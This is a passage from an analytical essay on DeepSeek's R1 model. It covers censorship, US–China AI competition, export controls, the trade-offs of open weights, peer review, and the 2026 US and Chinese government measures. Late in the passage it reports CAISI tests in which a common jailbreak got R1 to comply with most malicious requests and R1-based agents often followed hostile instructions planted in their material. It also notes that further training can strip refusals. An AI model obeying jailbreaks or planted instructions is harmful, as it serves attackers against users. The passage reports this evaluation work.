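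DeepSeek's paper describes mechanisms of both kinds, but discusses them as safety measures, not political censorship. The company runs a "risk control system" alongside the model. It also trained R1 with a reward for safe answers, using 106,000 examples labelled according to its own guidelines. Kambhampati was giving his impression of the refusals, which doesn't show how much of the censorship was in the weights. With R1, unlike o1, outsiders can test this by putting the same questions to DeepSeek's website and to a downloaded copy.

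## What R1 implied for US–China competition and AI governance

Many people concluded from R1 that the American lead was small and that American export controls, which limit the advanced chips companies may sell to China, had failed. They reasoned that R1 came close to the best American model and that DeepSeek had trained it cheaply on restricted chips.

Scientists disagreed from the start about how much R1 had changed competition in AI. Simon Lucey, director of the Australian Institute for Machine Learning, thought R1 had shaken the assumption that only those with the fastest chips can dominate AI. Shaanan Cohney of the University of Melbourne thought R1 had not fundamentally changed the field, because building a competitive model still took good data and enough computing power. Both comments are in Scimex's *New AI Chatbot DeepSeek shakes up the artificial intelligence industry* (2025),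 a collection of reactions from Australian researchers.

### Did R1 show that export controls had failed?

R1 came close to o1, but OpenAI already had a better model. In December 2024, a month before R1's release, OpenAI announced o1's successor, o3, which scored 87.7% on the GPQA Diamond science questions, compared with R1's 71.5%. The public could not yet use o3, so R1 was still close to the best model available. Anthony Cohn of the University of Leeds also found in early experiments that DeepSeek's model was worse than o1 at some kinds of spatial reasoning. He still thought it looked like the most competitive model from outside the United States, according to the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to new AI Chatbot DeepSeek*, a collection of comments from Britain and Ireland.

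Analysts quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *China's DeepSeek impresses. But is a 'fast follow' good enough in AI?* described China as a fast follower of American technology and thought it was far from challenging the leaders. Bank of America's analysts argued that DeepSeek's model depended on others developing larger models first. But Gregory Allen, who directs an AI centre at a Washington think tank, asked whether the United States would spend $500 billion only for China to "copy our homework for pennies on the dollar". Following may be enough, because a company has little time to earn back what it spent on an advance if a rival can match it within months.

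The premise about restricted chips is weaker, because Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until 2023. The 2022 rules allowed chips with high computing speed as long as their links to other chips were slow enough, a limit that DeepSeek worked around. R1 is therefore good evidence that the 2022 rules were too loose, which is how analysts in The Christian Science Monitor interpreted it, but it tells us little about the stricter rules that followed, especially because chips bought before a ban keep working for years.

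Some scientists got facts about the chips wrong. Daswin De Silva of La Trobe University told Scimex that DeepSeek had no access to Nvidia's AI hardware, but it had trained its models on Nvidia chips. Lukasz Piwek of the University of Bath told the Science Media Centre that training R1 had taken about 2,000 chips and 55 days, but those figures were for V3. He also compared the cost of that one training run with the tens of billions that American firms spend, much as New Atlas had done.

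Cohn and Harin Sellahewa of the University of Buckingham thought the shortage of chips had made DeepSeek more inventive. Sellahewa compared DeepSeek with the small British team that designed the ARM processor on a tight budget, a design now found in nearly all smartphones. DeepSeek's work to get around the H800's slow links partly supports this view. That doesn't mean the controls helped China, because DeepSeek's engineers could have spent that time on something else, and Cohn expected Western companies to look for the same savings.

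A cheaper training method helps every company that can use it, so the company with more chips stays ahead. Suppose a company's training capacity is its number of chips multiplied by how efficiently it uses them. DeepSeek published its methods, so an American company with five times as many chips can adopt them and still have five times DeepSeek's capacity. Cohney added that American firms had already been cutting their costs in a similar way.

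However, falling costs do limit how long a lead lasts. If they fall about fourfold a year, as Amodei estimated, and one company has r times as much computing power as another, the smaller one reaches the same level later by

delay in years = log r ÷ log 4.

The delay is six months with half the computing power, nine or ten months with a third, and about 20 months with a tenth. If the largest American companies had two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek, as Amodei guessed, DeepSeek would be six to ten months behind, but it took about four months to match o1. The calculation is crude because it assumes that both companies use their chips equally well and devote the same share of them to each model. It also ignores the possibility that DeepSeek trained on American models' answers, as US security agencies allege. That would have shortened the delay, and limits on chip sales do little to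 prevent it.

Export controls can slow a competitor down, but they can't keep it below a fixed level forever. Analysts told The Christian Science Monitor that the controls could not stop the flow of technology, but could make it harder and more expensive for China to keep up. A delay of some months might be very useful in a military competition or to a company trying to win customers, but it is much less useful if the United States wants to keep a dangerous ability out of China permanently.

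A few scientists doubted that the contest was mainly between countries. Neil Lawrence of the University of Cambridge called DeepSeek's innovations "relatively incremental", but he thought large firms had been buying computing power instead of thinking hard, which made the next big advance more likely to come from a newcomer. Lucey saw an opening for middle powers such as Australia to build their own AI. Many governments could pay for a training run like V3's, but acquiring the chips and repeating the earlier experiments behind it would take more money and time.

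### The gap since R1

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 followed in July 2025 and was the subject of Gibney's "Another DeepSeek moment" article. Xinhua, as a state agency, had an obvious interest in attributing that phrase to *Nature* itself. Even so, a second Chinese company had produced a model that invited comparison with R1, which suggests that R1's success was not a fluke and did not depend on one unusual firm.

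The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models in September 2025. The best American model in its tests beat the best of the three on almost every benchmark, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 renewed the debate over whether Chinese models had caught up with American ones.

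AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported in October that the chip controls had so far helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, while Chinese companies were finding workarounds and catching up. The US lead is easier to establish than its cause, because American companies also have more money to spend and nobody can observe how they would have done if China had been free to buy the same chips.

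Chinese models have meanwhile gained users abroad because they are cheap and improving. In January 2025 the argument was about whether America could keep its technology from China, but by mid-2026 China was also considering restrictions. According to AsiaOne, authorities in Beijing discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July 2026 whether to limit foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

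### Judging a model that cannot be recalled

R1 also intensified a disagreement about whether publishing a model's weights is safe. Outsiders can judge a model's risks much better if they can examine it, which is a reason to publish its weights and explain how it was made. But once other people have downloaded a model, the company that made it cannot withdraw or repair their copies, as it could if the model ran only on its own computers.

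Openness did help people get the facts right. Aaron Snoswell of Queensland University of Technology told Scimex that R1's release had finally revealed how reasoning models work. He named tree search, a systematic way of exploring many possible answers, as perhaps the most important ingredient. But R1 does not use tree search. DeepSeek had tried it and given it up, as anyone could read in the paper it released with the model. OpenAI had published no comparable account of o1.

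R1 is thought to be the first major LLM to go through peer review. Scientific American reports that DeepSeek responded to the referees by toning down language that made the model sound human and clarifying technical details, including what kinds of data it had used and how safe the model was. Lewis Tunstall, one of the referees, called the review "a very welcome precedent". He argued that unless companies normally share a large part of this process in public, it becomes very hard to tell whether their systems are dangerous. Huan Sun thought other firms should do the same.

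Tunstall's employer, Hugging Face, distributes open models, so he is not a neutral judge of openness, but his argument doesn't depend on his neutrality. Its weakness is that *Nature* published the paper almost eight months after DeepSeek released R1. By then, people had downloaded the model millions of times and DeepSeek had released a revised version. The referees could improve the public record of R1, but they had no say in whether it was safe to release. For that, they would need to see a model before its weights went online, and AI companies are unlikely to wait eight months for a journal.

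In the reviewed paper, DeepSeek rated R1's safety as moderate without added filters and better with the company's risk control system. People who download the weights don't get that system and have to supply a substitute. DeepSeek also acknowledges that further training can weaken the protections R1 learned. Open weights let a hospital adapt R1 to its own records, but they also let someone train it to stop refusing harmful requests.

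CAISI's results were more alarming. When its testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards, the revised R1 of May 2025 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, by planting hostile instructions in the material they worked with. Agents based on the revised R1 were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as those based on leading American models.

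CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also administers the export controls, so it has a stake in how DeepSeek compares with American companies. But other laboratories can download the same weights and repeat its tests. The figures measure how readily a model complies with a harmful request, not how much harm its answer could do. A weak model that always complies may be less dangerous than a strong one that occasionally does, but poor safeguards matter more as open models become more capable.

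### The measures of October 2026

Governments have treated DeepSeek as a risk both because the service collects data and because the technology spreads. Concerns about data arose immediately. Sellahewa pointed out that DeepSeek's privacy policy allowed the company to record users' keystroke patterns, which can identify a person, and that the company kept this information on servers in China. Uri Gal of the University of Sydney warned that Chinese law might require the company to give data to the authorities. South Korea restricted DeepSeek's use on government computers in February 2025 over such concerns, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

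The American order that gave the article its title came from the Department of Homeland Security. It requires federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove them from their computer systems. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), which quotes the order, dates it to 24 July 2026 and gives its legal basis as a 2018 law on federal supply chain security. Nagle (2026), in *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*, also dates it to July. The ban on buying took effect immediately, but the government didn't publish the order until 20 October, nearly three months later. TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* reported on the reaction in Beijing.

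The order does not apply to national security systems, and agencies can ask for exceptions. The Korea Times notes that private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek. A scientist at a private company can therefore still run R1, while one at a civilian agency such as NASA would need an exception.

Worries about data collection would justify banning DeepSeek's website and app, but they don't apply to a copy an agency runs on its own machines. The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", which seems to include software an American company built on downloaded weights. For such products, the relevant dangers come from the model itself, such as the weak safeguards CAISI found, or from depending on a Chinese supplier.

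China's proposal, published four days before the American order, has a different scope. It would control transfers of the technology behind online services, but not the services themselves. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), a joint announcement by China's Ministry of Commerce and its science ministry, proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents and computer clusters. The public could comment until 15 November. Until the final rules take effect, companies must register before they sell a listed technology abroad or license it for use there, and must state its recipient, purpose and approximate value.

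*商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026), a Xinhua report, sets out the commerce ministry's explanation of revisions to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. China would prohibit the export of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and would restrict the export of technology that helps to find security flaws in software. A company would need a licence to install a restricted model on a customer's computers abroad, because that would count as exporting technology, but not to let foreign customers use the same model through a website or app. The ministry said that most AI technology could still leave the country freely and that the rules did not target any particular country.

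The proposal is lenient towards open releases. Companies that publish AI technology openly would get a licence almost automatically, and technology already in the public domain would be exempt. R1's weights have been public since January 2025, so the new rules should not affect them. The licence would not be much of a barrier to the next open model either, but companies would have to tell the authorities what they planned to publish, and the authorities could later make the conditions stricter. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an article on the site ChinaTechNews, mentions concern that the rules could make it harder for Chinese companies to take their models overseas. It also reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, less than a week after the announcement. That claim comes from a social media account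 affiliated with China's state broadcaster.

China is also trying to shape the rules that other countries follow. In July 2025 it proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, the subject of Gibney's article late that year. In the export plan, the ministry gave countries a practical reason to join by promising easier transfers of technology between members for training, sharing and drawing up common rules. It presented this as part of helping poorer countries develop AI. This could widen access to the technology, and it would also give China influence over who gets it and on what terms.

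The two governments have continued some cooperation alongside these restrictions. AsiaOne reports that they agreed to keep decisions about nuclear weapons under human control, and that in September 2026 they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other.
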